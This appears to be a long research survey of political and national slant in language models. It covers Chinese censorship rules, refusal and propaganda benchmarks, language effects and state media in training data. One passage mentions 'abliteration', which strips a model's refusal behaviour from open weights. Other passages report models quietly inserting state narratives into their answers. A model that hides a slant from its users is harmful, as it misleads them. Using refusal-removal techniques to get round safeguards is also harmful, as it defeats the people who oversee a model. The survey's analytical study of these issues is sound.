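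People also rarely ask a chatbot for a five-point rating. Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, instead used writing tasks, such as a letter to a boss or the plot of a novel. (Röttger is also one of the critics of the Political Compass quiz.) They grouped 13,374 news articles by subject and chose 60 issues, half from American coverage of China and half from Chinese coverage of the United States. They combined each issue with 100 templates, three framings and two languages, which produced 36,000 prompts for each of four models. To choose an LLM judge, they checked six candidates against 500 human-labelled answers. The judge then classified each text on a scale from entirely supportive to entirely critical.

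The table adds together the texts that Lim and Röttger classed as mostly or entirely critical, as a percentage of all answers.

| Model | Issues from US news about China: English | Same issues: Chinese | Issues from Chinese news about the US: English | Same issues: Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (US) | 33.4 | 17.9 | 10.5 | 8.1 |
| Llama 3.3 (US) | 39.7 | 32.6 | 17.8 | 16.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (China) | 34.1 | 14.8 | 19.2 | 30.2 |
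| Qwen 3 (China) | 27.1 | 10.8 | 19.0 | 30.4 |

DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini were about equally critical on the China issues in English, and both were much less critical in Chinese. On Xi's approach to governing, GPT-4o-mini wrote mostly neutral texts in English but usually supportive ones in Chinese. On the American issues, switching to Chinese hardly changed the American models' responses but made the Chinese models' responses considerably more critical.

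Lim and Röttger compared the effects of language and country of origin using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two groups of answers are divided among the categories in the same proportions and rises as the proportions differ. Changing only the language gave an average divergence of 0.0663, and changing only the country gave 0.0559. Language therefore mattered somewhat more overall, particularly on Chinese subjects such as the country's handling of COVID-19. Origin mattered more on several American subjects, including economic policy and influence in Latin America. The comparison included only two models from each country, so a different choice of models might have reversed the overall order.

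*Clash of Languages* (2026) also points to language as a separate influence. It compares what 11 models treat as the neutral position on a topic across 16 languages. The widest gap was between Arabic and Japanese on democracy. Chinese and Portuguese were also far apart on public transport, and because the difference was in the same direction in all 11 models, it is unlikely to come from one company's politics. On China, Waight and colleagues attribute part of the difference between languages to state control of the media.

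A result from Russia fits poorly with the idea that models share their makers' politics. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Russian institutions, covers 109 events from conflicts involving Britain, the United States, China and the Soviet Union. Each event has a neutral description and two opposing national accounts. Models could choose either account, call both equally correct or reject both.

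GigaChat-Max, from the Russian state-owned bank Sberbank, chose the American account over the Soviet one 64% of the time. In disputes between the United States and China, it chose the American account in 71% of answers and the Chinese one in 14%. The Chinese model Qwen 2.5 also chose the American account more often than the Chinese one, by 31% to 21%, though it most often called the two equally correct. The test covered only 14 disputes between the United States and China, each tested three times, so Qwen's gap is four answers out of 42, which is small enough to dismiss. GigaChat's gap is 24 answers, which is too large to dismiss for the same reason.

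GigaChat chose the American account 71% of the time when the accounts were unlabelled, but only 14% of the time when Salnikov and colleagues labelled each one with its country. With the labels, it called the two accounts equally correct 62% of the time. The American accounts may have been more convincing without labels, and the labels may have prompted more cautious answers. The researchers had used Grok, DeepSeek and Gemini to help write some of the accounts, and drew the events mostly from Wikipedia, so the texts may already have favoured a Western version of events. An instruction to be unbiased changed little, but an instruction to answer as a Chinese patriot made every model choose the Chinese account at least 92% of the time.

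### Does building at home bring a home viewpoint?

Many governments hope a national model will suit their country better than an American one. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments making this choice, argues that a local or heavily customised model can reflect a country's taboos, religious beliefs and political context. Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, has similarly told governments that such a system "codifies your culture".

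One European model that fits the pattern is Teuken, which the German-led project OpenGPT-X designed to reflect European values better than models centred on English. On the map by Buyl and colleagues, Teuken was an outlier on the progressive side when it answered in French and Spanish. Mistral does not fit the pattern, at least on Macron. European models also do not form a single group, since Mistral and Teuken come from different companies, support different languages and differ greatly in size.

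The two Gulf models, Jais from the Emirati company G42 and Silma from Saudi Arabia, were at the conservative end of the same map, as might be expected of models from two conservative monarchies. Jais has 30 billion parameters, Silma 9 billion and Teuken 7 billion, compared with 405 billion for the largest model in the study. All three are among the five smallest models whose size the researchers could give or estimate. Their unusual positions could reflect their origin, languages or limited ability, and the study was not designed to tell these apart.

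A model built in a country can also know less about it than a foreign model does. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models in six languages on questions from citizenship tests, school exams and similar sources. One question was which of four festivals was not among the main holidays of Korea's Joseon dynasty. On the Korean questions, HyperClovaX, from the Korean company Naver, scored 72% and GPT-4o scored 88%. GPT-4o also beat a specialised Thai model by 27 percentage points on the Thai questions and did far better than a Nordic model on the Norwegian ones. However, the Chinese model Qwen scored 85% on the Chinese questions, compared with 82% for GPT-4o.

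These tests measure knowledge, not political preference. A model could know every Korean holiday and still describe Korean politics from an American standpoint, or know few of them and still repeat a Korean government's position faithfully. "National" can also be a loose description of the models tested. The Thai and Nordic models are versions of Meta's Llama with further training on local text, so an American company made many of the decisions that shaped them.

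The evidence on Indian models concerns a different skill. *IndRegBias* (2026) tested whether models could recognise prejudice against particular Indian regions in social media comments, many of which mix English with Indian languages. Sarvam-M, an Indian model with 24 billion parameters, generally did poorly, while Krutrim-2, also Indian, did better. The test did not measure whether the models take India's side in disputes such as Kashmir.

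Even Chinese models give rather American answers to questions about moral values. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave ten Chinese and ten American models two surveys that thousands of people in both countries had answered. One covers moral intuitions, such as whether children should learn loyalty to their country. The other is the World Values Survey, from which they used 19 questions about whether acts such as divorce or euthanasia can be justified. They adjusted for the tendency to give high or low ratings in general, then measured how closely each model's pattern of answers matched each person's.

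All the models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the World Values Survey, this lean was slightly weaker in Chinese models, by about a tenth of its overall size. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model that it was Chinese, reduced the lean only slightly. The survey of moral intuitions is weaker evidence, because the Chinese participants' average answers were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) similarly reports that DeepSeek-R1's opinions were close to those of people in the United States, Canada and Chile.

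This does not necessarily contradict the Ghent results. Haslett and colleagues left out questions about political regimes, partly because the survey had no Chinese answers to them. A model can give fairly American answers about divorce and still follow Beijing's line on Hong Kong's opposition, particularly if its developer intervened only on subjects that the Chinese government cares about. National slant may therefore be limited to certain subjects, and how much of it a study finds will depend on whether its questions are about dissidents, presidents or euthanasia.

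### Separating the maker from the data

Buyl and colleagues argue that training text in different languages cannot fully explain the differences, since models from different regions also differed. They think developers' choices contributed, but say they did not try to identify the causes. Lim and Röttger likewise describe their findings about origin as purely descriptive. A Chinese company tends to use more Chinese text, hire Chinese raters, sell to Chinese customers and obey Chinese law. If its model favours Beijing, a comparison with an American model cannot show which of these was responsible.

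Comparing a model before and after post-training gets closer to an answer, because both versions share the same pretraining data. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, did this with seven pairs of open-weight models, three Western and four Chinese, with between 7 and 9 billion parameters. They wrote short stories about conflicts between two countries. In one, a military plane from country A enters country B's airspace and B shoots it down. They filled in the names of real countries, varied the order and the roles, and asked which country had acted more justifiably and which less. A score for each model came from the probabilities it gave to the two answers:

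score = log P(country A) − log P(country B)

A score of 0 means no preference, +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in favour of country A, and +3 means about 20 to 1. Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15 for China before post-training, which was not statistically different from 0, and +2.91 afterwards. Post-training also moved the other models, in six of the seven cases in the direction one would expect from the maker's country. The three Western models became less favourable to China, as did the one exception, Yi, from the Chinese company 01.AI.

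Bladon and Bent replaced the real countries with invented ones to test whether Qwen was only repeating claims about China from its training data. Qwen favoured the Chinese-sounding "Zhaodong" most and the English-sounding "Bretherland" least, while Mistral preferred Bretherland. Telling Qwen to be as neutral as possible roughly halved its preference for the real China.

The Qwen result is strong evidence that post-training can create or expose a national preference. The evidence for the general claim in the paper's title is much weaker. Six out of seven could easily happen by chance, and Qwen was the only Chinese model that ended up clearly favouring China. The test may also have missed preferences in the base models, which are not trained to answer questions. Ceron and colleagues found a strong link between training data and political stance in two of their three base models, although they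 studied domestic policy. When Bladon and Bent let Qwen explain its reasoning before choosing, its score fell from +2.91 to +0.84 and it chose China about as often as the other country.

Even with this design, results may depend on the language of the test. Mistral's post-trained model scored −1.46 for France in English and +0.45 in French. The size of the change is uncertain because this was the only French model, and in English it gave very little probability to either permitted answer. If the effect is real, someone testing Mistral only in English would conclude that its French origin made no difference.

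"Models reflect their creators" therefore reasonably summarizes some differences between companies, but a model's country is a poor guide to its views. It would have led to wrong predictions about GigaChat's choice of historical accounts, Mistral's responses about Macron and Chinese models' moral values. For a better test, developers would need to publish the model after every stage of training, or two teams in different countries would need to post-train the same base model for the same users. Bladon and Bent recommend publishing the model after each stage because they could not tell whether example answers, human ratings or safety training had changed Qwen, or whether Alibaba had intended the change.

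The comparisons also complicate the prediction that capable models will converge. Haslett and colleagues cite several studies in which larger and newer models answered ethical dilemmas more consistently across languages. This seems to support the prediction, but they point out that a model can become consistent by giving Western answers in every language. Someone in Beijing who asks about euthanasia would then get the same answer as someone in Boston, and that answer would still be closer to what most Americans think.

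## Chinese models on questions sensitive to Beijing

Chinese law regulates the political content of public chatbots, which makes Chinese models a difficult test for the idea that greater capability removes slant. The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since 15 August 2023. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, describe them as an extension of the country's older internet censorship. Companies police their own platforms, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) oversees the companies and can fine them or shut them down.

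A service must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. Its provider has to use lawful training data, register its algorithms and prevent illegal output by screening answers and retraining the model. Providers also need a security assessment before they release a service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a phrase broad enough to cover any popular chatbot.

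The measures don't specify how much forbidden output is too much, but GB/T 45654-2025, a technical standard that took effect in November 2025, sets thresholds. According to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS) in Slovakia, providers must submit a test of 2,000 questions, and the model must either refuse or answer within state-approved limits on at least 90% of them. It may refuse no more than 5% of the harmless questions. Providers must also keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had completed the registration.

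A refusal and an official answer are equally acceptable under the 90% rule, but a model that refuses too often could fail the 5% rule. This gives developers some reason to train a model to give the official answer rather than refuse. The incentive may be weak, since CEIAS thinks the companies probably write the harmless questions themselves.

### How developers comply

Chinese companies filter training data, change their models' behaviour in post-training, and add filters to the finished service. After a campaign in 2025, the CAC, China's internet regulator, reported that BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that two other companies had improved the software that blocks sensitive content.

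Filtering the training data cannot fully prevent a model from producing forbidden content. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, point out that the datasets are too large to clean completely, and that a model can invent forbidden content even if it never read any. Post-training is also unreliable, because users keep finding prompts that get around it.

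Some evidence about post-training comes from Alibaba's Qwen3. For China Media Project's *Tokens of AI Bias* (2026), researchers asked the model about China's international reputation and wrote the first line of its reasoning, so that it had to continue a sentence about its "fine-tuning knowledge". Axios' *Chinese AI models push pro-China views* (2026) reports that Qwen3 then listed guidelines such as focusing on China's achievements and avoiding negative statements. For other countries, the guideline was to be "neutral and objective". Models can invent rules, so the list may not match anything Alibaba wrote, but the difference between China and the other countries is harder to explain as an accident.

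Chinese chat services also use filters to block sensitive material that training doesn't stop a model from discussing. In March 2025, Ablove and colleagues sent 80 sensitive queries, each in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, to the chat services of Baidu, DeepSeek, ByteDance, Moonshot and Alibaba. They intercepted the traffic between the browser and the server to see where the blocking happened. Some services blocked questions before the model received them, and did so very consistently. Services blocked finished answers less consistently, and sometimes a nearly complete answer had already reached the user's computer, although the browser no longer displayed it. The researchers also found filters on web searches.

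### Refusals and errors

Pan and Xu measured the combined effect of training data and post-training by querying models directly rather than through chat websites. They wrote 145 questions about Chinese politics, based on events censored on social media, reports by Human Rights Watch, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. They asked most models each question 100 times, in separate conversations. The four Chinese models were BaiChuan, ChatGLM and Baidu's Ernie Bot from 2023, and DeepSeek from 2025. The five American models were two versions of Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

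When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of them, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8%. The Chinese models' answers were generally shorter, even when refusals were excluded. BaiChuan's answers averaged 172 characters.

Pan and Xu also counted answers that missed every key point, such as one about the journalist Gao Yu that left out her profession and her arrest. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers did so, compared with 6% to 10% for the GPT models. BaiChuan and ChatGLM, at about 8%, were no worse than the American models. Some of these answers disputed the question and others avoided it. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who had worked on nuclear weapons.

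The false answer about Liu may be an ordinary hallucination by a model trained on too little text about him, and a more capable model would probably answer correctly. Greater capability seems less likely to remove the refusals. Each model refused less often in English than in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models, which suggests that Chinese training data isn't the main cause. Most of that gap disappeared on the 30 least sensitive questions, so the Chinese models don't seem to refuse more simply because they are weaker or more cautious.

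Pan and Xu infer that companies restrict their models to comply with the rules, but say their study cannot prove it. ChatGLM, the most open of the four, was also the only one they tested in a version that predates the 2023 measures. Its openness fits their explanation, but ChatGLM's academic origins could also account for it.

### From refusal to endorsement

More recent tests separate refusals from answers that repeat the official position. On 28 September 2026, the German company Aleph Alpha published a benchmark of 967 hand-picked questions on subjects such as Tiananmen, Taiwan, Xinjiang and internet censorship. Its grading system sorted answers into balanced explanations, statements of the Communist Party's position, evasions and refusals. According to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), a Czech report on the benchmark, six models from Alibaba,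 DeepSeek and Moonshot gave balanced answers 17% to 41% of the time, compared with 70% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 92% for Mistral Small, from France.

Aleph Alpha sells AI to governments and companies that want to avoid depending on foreign suppliers, so it gains when Chinese models look bad. Jarvis AI points this out and adds that Aleph Alpha published its method and examples for others to check. The benchmark gives little support to the idea that more capable models are more balanced, since the small French model scored well above Claude.

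DeepSeek's V4 Pro refused about two-thirds of the questions. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 showed a less obvious slant when Aleph Alpha asked it about censorship in the United States. Its answer began with a fairly balanced account of American conditions and ended with a defense of China's way of governing the internet. A reader who knew little about China might not have noticed the change of subject.

The American testing company Vals AI found a similar division in October 2026. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) describes how the company put hundreds of questions to Chinese, American and other models in English, Russian, Spanish, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. The questions asked for facts, opinions or views on what should be done, and the models gave free-form answers. DeepSeek's latest model often refused to answer, but other recent Chinese models rarely refused and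 often endorsed the Chinese government's position instead.

This looks like a large change from the refusal rates Pan and Xu found in 2023 models, although the two studies used different questions and mostly different companies' models. Shifts like this, from refusal to reframing, led Yang and colleagues to score the two separately.

Chinese models sometimes departed from Beijing's official position. When Vals AI asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash, from the Beijing company Z.ai, answered "Yes" and added that the United Nations, journalists and several governments had documented the violations extensively. Ozerov also reports highly critical answers from other Chinese models, while some models from outside China occasionally repeated Beijing's narratives.

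Vals AI's scale runs from −1 (least pro-China) to +1 (most pro-China). An answer counts as pro-China if it agrees with official positions, describes the government in terms that a Western liberal democrat would consider positive, or favours government authority on a question of values. The scale therefore measures agreement rather than accuracy, even on factual questions. For example, a model that correctly said the People's Republic has held China's seat at the United Nations since 1971 would presumably score as pro-China, because Beijing often says the same. A score near 0 is also ambiguous, because mixed answers count as 0 and refusals can too.

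### Language, location and format

Most of the models Vals AI tested gave answers more favourable to China in Simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish. The differences were much larger in Chinese models than in American ones. Answers were slightly less favourable in Traditional characters than in Simplified ones.

CEIAS found a similar effect on questions not about China. In April 2026, its researcher asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 36 countries and Taiwan, on subjects from cooking to political opposition. Claude scored how far each answer drifted from the country in the question towards China. When asked how Australia views the international order, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 soon moved on to the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party. For the ten most sensitive topics, the table gives the percentage of answers in which material about China displaced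 a substantial part of the answer.

| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41 | 83 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35 | 75 |
| GLM-5 | 8 | 62 |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14 | about 14 |

How often answers drifted depended on the subject, not on whether a country was friendly or hostile to China. Kimi's answers about political opposition drifted 69% of the time, but answers about food and geography normally did not drift unless the place was Taiwan. Even when asked about Taiwan's national cuisine, Qwen began by stating that the island is an inalienable part of China. Qwen was among the models that drifted least overall, but it failed 97.5% of the questions about Taiwan.

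CEIAS accessed the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to various hosting companies, some of which may add their own instructions. Its results show what a developer using that service might get, which may differ from what the same model would produce on a private computer. CEIAS also asked each question only once in each language.

Language does not always matter so much. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports that, across more than 100 prompts, chatbots from DeepSeek, Baidu and Alibaba gave almost the same answers in English, French and Japanese as in Mandarin. The tests used consumer chatbots, so filters on those services may have narrowed the differences between languages.

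Vals AI suspected that models use the language of a question to infer what kind of answer the user expects. To test this, it kept the questions the same and added a system prompt telling the model it was working at a company in a particular country. Placing the company in the United States generally made answers less favourable to China, with no change in the models' capability. For some models, answers were more favourable when the company was in mainland China.

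The results also changed, sometimes substantially, when Vals AI forced models to answer yes or no in a fixed format. The models then reasoned much more about what response was expected of them. Röttger and colleagues had found the same sensitivity to format in political quizzes, and it affects any audit that relies on multiple choice.

Chinese models usually became less slanted when Vals AI ran them as coding agents, inside software that lets a model use tools and carry out tasks. They refused less often and endorsed fewer official positions. One possible reason is that developers train models how to answer political questions mainly on ordinary chats, which look very different from an agent's long technical instructions. If so, the slant could return once developers extend that training to agents.

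Some models inserted official terms implying that Taiwan is part of China into tasks that were only loosely political, and so did OpenAI's latest image model. Someone who asked for a chart or a form could pass this wording on if they didn't check the place names.

### Stronger models under the same rules

DeepSeek's models allow the best comparison over time, because the company built several on the same foundation. The non-profit SpeechMap.ai asked them 50 sensitive questions about China in Chinese, English and Finnish, and had an AI model classify the answers as complete, evasive or refused. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) reports that V3, released in December 2024, gave complete answers to 52% of the questions in Chinese. The figure fell to 30% for the reasoning model R1, released the following month, and to 2% for the updated R1-0528, released in May 2025.

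R1-0528 was clearly the more capable of the two R1 models. In tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), it scored 44.6% on a set of real programming problems, up from 25.4% for the earlier R1, and 81.3% on graduate-level science questions, up from 72.6%. Both R1 models were built on V3, so the loss of openness must have come mainly from later training rather than from different pretraining text.

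In English, R1-0528 was slightly more open than R1. A general effect of capability should not have moved the English and Chinese answers in opposite directions, but a developer that cared most about Chinese readers might well have moved them that way. China Media Project suggests that success brought DeepSeek closer attention from the government. DeepSeek's chief executive met the premier in January 2025 and attended a meeting chaired by Xi Jinping the next month. By the end of February, 72 local governments were adapting its model for their services. The timing is consistent with government influence, but nobody outside the company knows what instructions, if any, it received.

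In May 2026, CAISI called the newer V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had yet evaluated, at about the level of OpenAI's GPT-5. *Model Audit*, a 2026 follow-up to Waight and colleagues' work, asked nine models 828 questions about the leaders, countries and institutions of six nations. V4 Pro refused 22.5% of the prompts in one or both languages. Judges found the Chinese-language answer more favourable in only 59% of the remaining pairs of answers about China, which at first sight suggests a mild slant.

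V4 Pro's English answers were already strongly favourable to Beijing. They described China's political system as a "whole-process people's democracy", an official slogan. The companion *Cross-Model Audit* therefore compared the models with one another and rated them on a single scale, using a method similar to chess ratings. V4 Pro was the most pro-China of the nine models in both languages. Its odds of giving the more favourable answer were about 40 times the average model's. The researchers had left out questions that a model refused, so refusals cannot explain this result.

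Vals AI tested R1 and the newer V4.1 Flash. R1 comes first and V4.1 Flash fifth in its chart, which appears to run from the most to the least pro-China model. That might be a modest improvement, but V4.1 Flash often refuses to answer. If each refusal counts as 0, refusals move a model's score towards the middle of the scale without making any of its answers fairer.

Evidence on models from other Chinese companies is mixed. CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model when it came out in November 2025. Its answers in Chinese agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party talking points in CAISI's test, a rate similar to that of R1-0528, which CAISI considered the most censored Chinese model it had tested. Kimi's answers in English agreed with 7%.

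CAISI has a stake in the results it reports. In September 2025, it announced that DeepSeek's models had echoed four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as American ones, and the US commerce secretary said in the same announcement that the findings showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's 2026 reports on DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 focused on capability and security and included no political test, so its figures cannot show whether the stronger 2026 models are less slanted.

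Z.ai's models seem to offer the best evidence of improvement. Lingua Sinica, a publication about Chinese-language media, found that the older GLM-4.7 consistently failed on sensitive subjects and tended to stop reasoning as soon as it reached a sensitive element, such as a mention of activists. GLM-5.3 Flash answered at least one such question bluntly. But GLM-5, which came between them, drifted in 8% of its English answers to CEIAS's sensitive questions and 62% of its Mandarin answers. Testing in English may therefore show a new openness that Chinese readers would not see.

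Companies under the same law also make different choices. In Vals AI's chart, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max comes second, while Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro comes below Google's Gemini 4. *Attempting to Quantify Chinese Bias in Open Source LLMs* also found a wide spread, with an earlier Qwen model far less biased than one from MiniMax. In Vals AI's chart, the newest models from those two companies are in the opposite order. The tests differ, so neither company has necessarily changed its approach, but the spread suggests that the rules leave developers some freedom.

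The restrictions have not forced Chinese companies to choose between compliance and quality. ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots* rated the leading Chinese models close behind ChatGPT in 2024 on questions that did not trigger censorship. A developer that can make a model both strong and compliant has no technical reason to remove the slant.

### What outsiders can remove

Anyone can retrain an open-weight model, and many businesses build on Chinese ones. According to the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence*, 39% of the retrained models that appeared on the sharing site Hugging Face in the first half of 2025 were based on Qwen models. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (2026) reports more than 3 billion downloads of Qwen and names Airbnb and Uber among its users.

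Refusals are easier to remove than slanted answers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) mentions "abliteration", which suppresses the internal pattern behind a model's refusals, as one of several methods that work on open-weight models. But a model that no longer refuses may still give Beijing's position. The modified Qwen that Ko tested answered, in three scripts and languages, that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic.

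Retraining a model on new answers reduces the slant more. Ozerov found that some retrained versions of Qwen leaned less towards China and endorsed fewer official positions than the original, though the original lean could "still creep out". JadeGate's *What Chinese LLMs Censor (And What They Don't)* gives a similar warning about two retrained versions of R1, Perplexity's R1 1776 and Multiverse's R1 Slim. It is an anonymous blog and weak evidence by itself, but it agrees with Ozerov's tests. These versions became less slanted because people trained them to be, which did not require a more capable model.

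Slant can also pass from Chinese models into American ones. Aleph Alpha found the party line in 17% of the answers from NVIDIA's Nemotron Cascade 2, and attributed this to training examples generated by DeepSeek and Qwen models. Jarvis AI reports that there were about 3,500 of these among 9.3 million examples, or less than 0.04%. Either a very small number of examples can change a model's politics, or part of Nemotron's slant had another source, such as Chinese text in its pretraining data.

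## Government-controlled media in the training data of American models

American models can also pick up a government's language from ordinary web pages, without copying a Chinese model or obeying Chinese law. Waight and colleagues documented this best, in a May 2026 *Nature* paper that compared GPT-3.5's answers in Chinese and English. They use the term "state-coordinated media" for news text that a government scripts or selects, whichever outlet prints it. In China, for example, both party and commercial newspapers carry articles scripted by the Communist Party's Publicity Department.

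The paper combines six studies and acknowledges that none is decisive alone. Together, they examine whether such text gets into training data, whether it changes a model's answers, and whether commercial models behave as one would expect if they had learned from it.

### Official wording in the training data

Waight and colleagues began with about 530,000 newspaper articles that the central government had scripted, and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches "Xi Jinping Thought". They then looked for the same wording in CulturaX, an open training set built from Common Crawl. Its Chinese portion has about 189 million documents.

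To compare two documents, they counted every sequence of five words in each. If a and b are the two lists of counts, then:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The score is 0 when the documents have no five-word sequence in common and 1 when they use the same sequences in the same proportions. The researchers counted scores of 0.2 or higher as matches. The threshold is low because web pages also contain advertisements and other unrelated text. Two research assistants checked it by reading a sample of pairs. Among pairs scoring between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant judged that 86% involved copying, either between the two documents or from a common source, and the other judged that 95% did.

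About 3.1 million Chinese documents matched, or 1.64% of the total, roughly 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Documents about football or the weather matched at close to the average rate, but the rate reached 24% for documents mentioning certain political leaders and institutions. A model trained on this collection would therefore learn much of what it knows in Chinese about the country's politics from text that repeats official phrasing.

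Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who excluded those sites would miss most of the copied text. But a match means only that a page shares wording with an official article, so a blog post that quoted a speech by Xi Jinping at length to criticise it could also match.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the second study tested what their models had memorised. The researchers selected 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of state-coordinated media and a similar number typical of other Chinese web text. They gave each model the first ten words and counted the phrase as memorised if the model's ending was close to the original. The five models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state-media phrases, at least as high as their rates for the other phrases. A stricter definition of "close" roughly halved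 the rates.

In a further test with longer passages, Claude 3 Opus was given the start of an official report on Xi's condolence message after the 2020 Beirut explosion, and it closely reproduced the rest.

Memorisation better explains why models can complete official political phrases than the idea that these phrases have few possible endings. In a sample of about 9.5 million web documents, the researchers found only one ending for 44% of the general phrases but for only about 6% of the official ones, which made the official phrases harder to guess.

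### What scripted news does to a model

A model can memorise a slogan without expressing the view behind it in its answers. To test the effect on answers, the third study took Llama 2, a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta whose training data contained very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining separately on three sets of Chinese documents, producing three versions. The first set was scripted news. The second was news that the state controlled but had not scripted, matched to the scripted articles by topic, year and length. The third was a sample from CulturaX, with documents that matched official material removed.

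All the versions then received the same post-training, almost entirely in English, so that they could answer questions. GPT-4o compared their answers to 144 questions about China with those of a Llama 2 model that had the same post-training but no extra Chinese text. The table paraphrases their answers, originally in Chinese, to the question "Is China an autocracy?"

| Extra training text | Answer |
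|---|---|
| None | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government |
| General Chinese web text | Yes, a unitary state led by the Communist Party |
| State-controlled news, not scripted | No, a unitary socialist state with a hybrid political system |
| Scripted news | No, its socialist system is a form of democracy |

After training on 6,400 examples of scripted news, the model gave the answer more favourable to the government almost 80% of the time. Some effect from government articles is unsurprising, so the comparison with the other two versions matters more. Unscripted news and the sample of Chinese web text also made the model more favourable to the government, but scripted news had the strongest effect. This suggests that neither exposure to Chinese text nor the choice of events that Chinese newspapers cover fully explains the result.

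The ordering is an average, and some individual answers do not follow it. When the researchers asked whether Chinese local elections are fair and just, the version trained on general web text answered yes and wrongly described the system as multi-party. The version trained on unscripted news gave a more critical answer, which mentioned that candidates need government approval. The matching was also approximate. Its topic categories were as broad as "business and finance", so some of the difference could come from subject matter they did not capture.

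Commercial training differs from the experiment in ways that probably weaken the effect. In the experiment, the Chinese articles came at the end of pretraining, and documents seen later in training influence a model more, as the researchers also note in Good Authority, a political science publication. The post-training was also brief. When Waight and colleagues translated its examples into Chinese, the scripted news had less influence, even though the examples were general instructions that did not correct propaganda. A company that does far more post-training in Chinese might reduce that influence further. The main result still held when they repeated the experiment with the newer Llama 3.1.

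The extra training changed answers most in Simplified Chinese, followed by Traditional Chinese and Japanese, and then Korean. This order follows how many of the units of text that the model processes each language shares with Simplified Chinese. English answers about China also became more favourable, but less so. If commercial models have learned from the same kind of text, their answers should be more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English.

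### The same question in two languages

In the human comparison of GPT-3.5's answers, research assistants judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable than the answer to the English prompt 75.3% of the time on questions about China and 52.8% of the time on other subjects. The second figure is not statistically different from chance, but the questions on other subjects fell roughly into two groups, one where most of the assistants chose the answer to the Chinese prompt and one where most chose the answer to the English prompt. Switching to Chinese therefore did affect answers about other countries, but in both directions.

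Waight and colleagues extended the test to four models, using LLM judges and 828 questions about six countries. All four gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese, and the gap between languages was wider in the larger models. Vals AI later found a similar language effect in newer models. Several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, while answers about the United States and Britain showed no clear pattern. This is consistent with the explanation that the bias comes from state media in the training data, since China's official outlets also defend friendly authoritarian governments.

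The slant in American models is still much weaker than in Chinese ones. In a direct comparison of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, DeepSeek's answer was more favourable to China for 99% of the questions.

The language of a question could affect a model's answers for reasons other than state media. Chinese speakers may write more warmly about their country without any direction from the state, and the general web text in the Llama experiment did have some effect. A model may also use the language of a question as a clue to what the user wants to hear. The comparison of commercial models cannot separate these explanations, so the case for state media's influence also depends on the evidence that official text is in the training data and has an unusually strong effect.

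The fifth study used questions from real people, which are often less blunt than "Is Xi Jinping a dictator?" It drew 822 prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations that people agreed to share in return for free use of ChatGPT, and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All mentioned Xi or the Communist Party. The models again answered more favourably in Chinese.

The researchers also estimated that only 1.7% of the Chinese-language ChatGPT conversations in the WildChat dataset began with a message about Chinese politics. In a hand-checked sample of 98 such conversations, 29 sought information or an opinion, such as how to evaluate the former premier Li Keqiang. Another 46 asked for a piece of writing, often for school or work. Readers of such texts may not know that a chatbot influenced the wording.

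### Press freedom in 37 countries

China has an unusually large and well-documented system of media control. To see whether the pattern extends beyond China, Waight and colleagues looked for countries that are home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. Turkish text about Turkey in a model's training data, for instance, comes largely from Turkey's media. Arabic and Spanish do not qualify, because many countries with different media systems use them.

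The researchers found 37 suitable countries and asked four models about 134 questions on each, in the national language and in English. They compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index from the campaign group Reporters Without Borders. In countries with less press freedom, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable to the country than answers in English. In the freest countries there was little difference, or the national-language answers were slightly more critical. Part of the overall pattern may therefore come from a free press reporting bad news about its own government.

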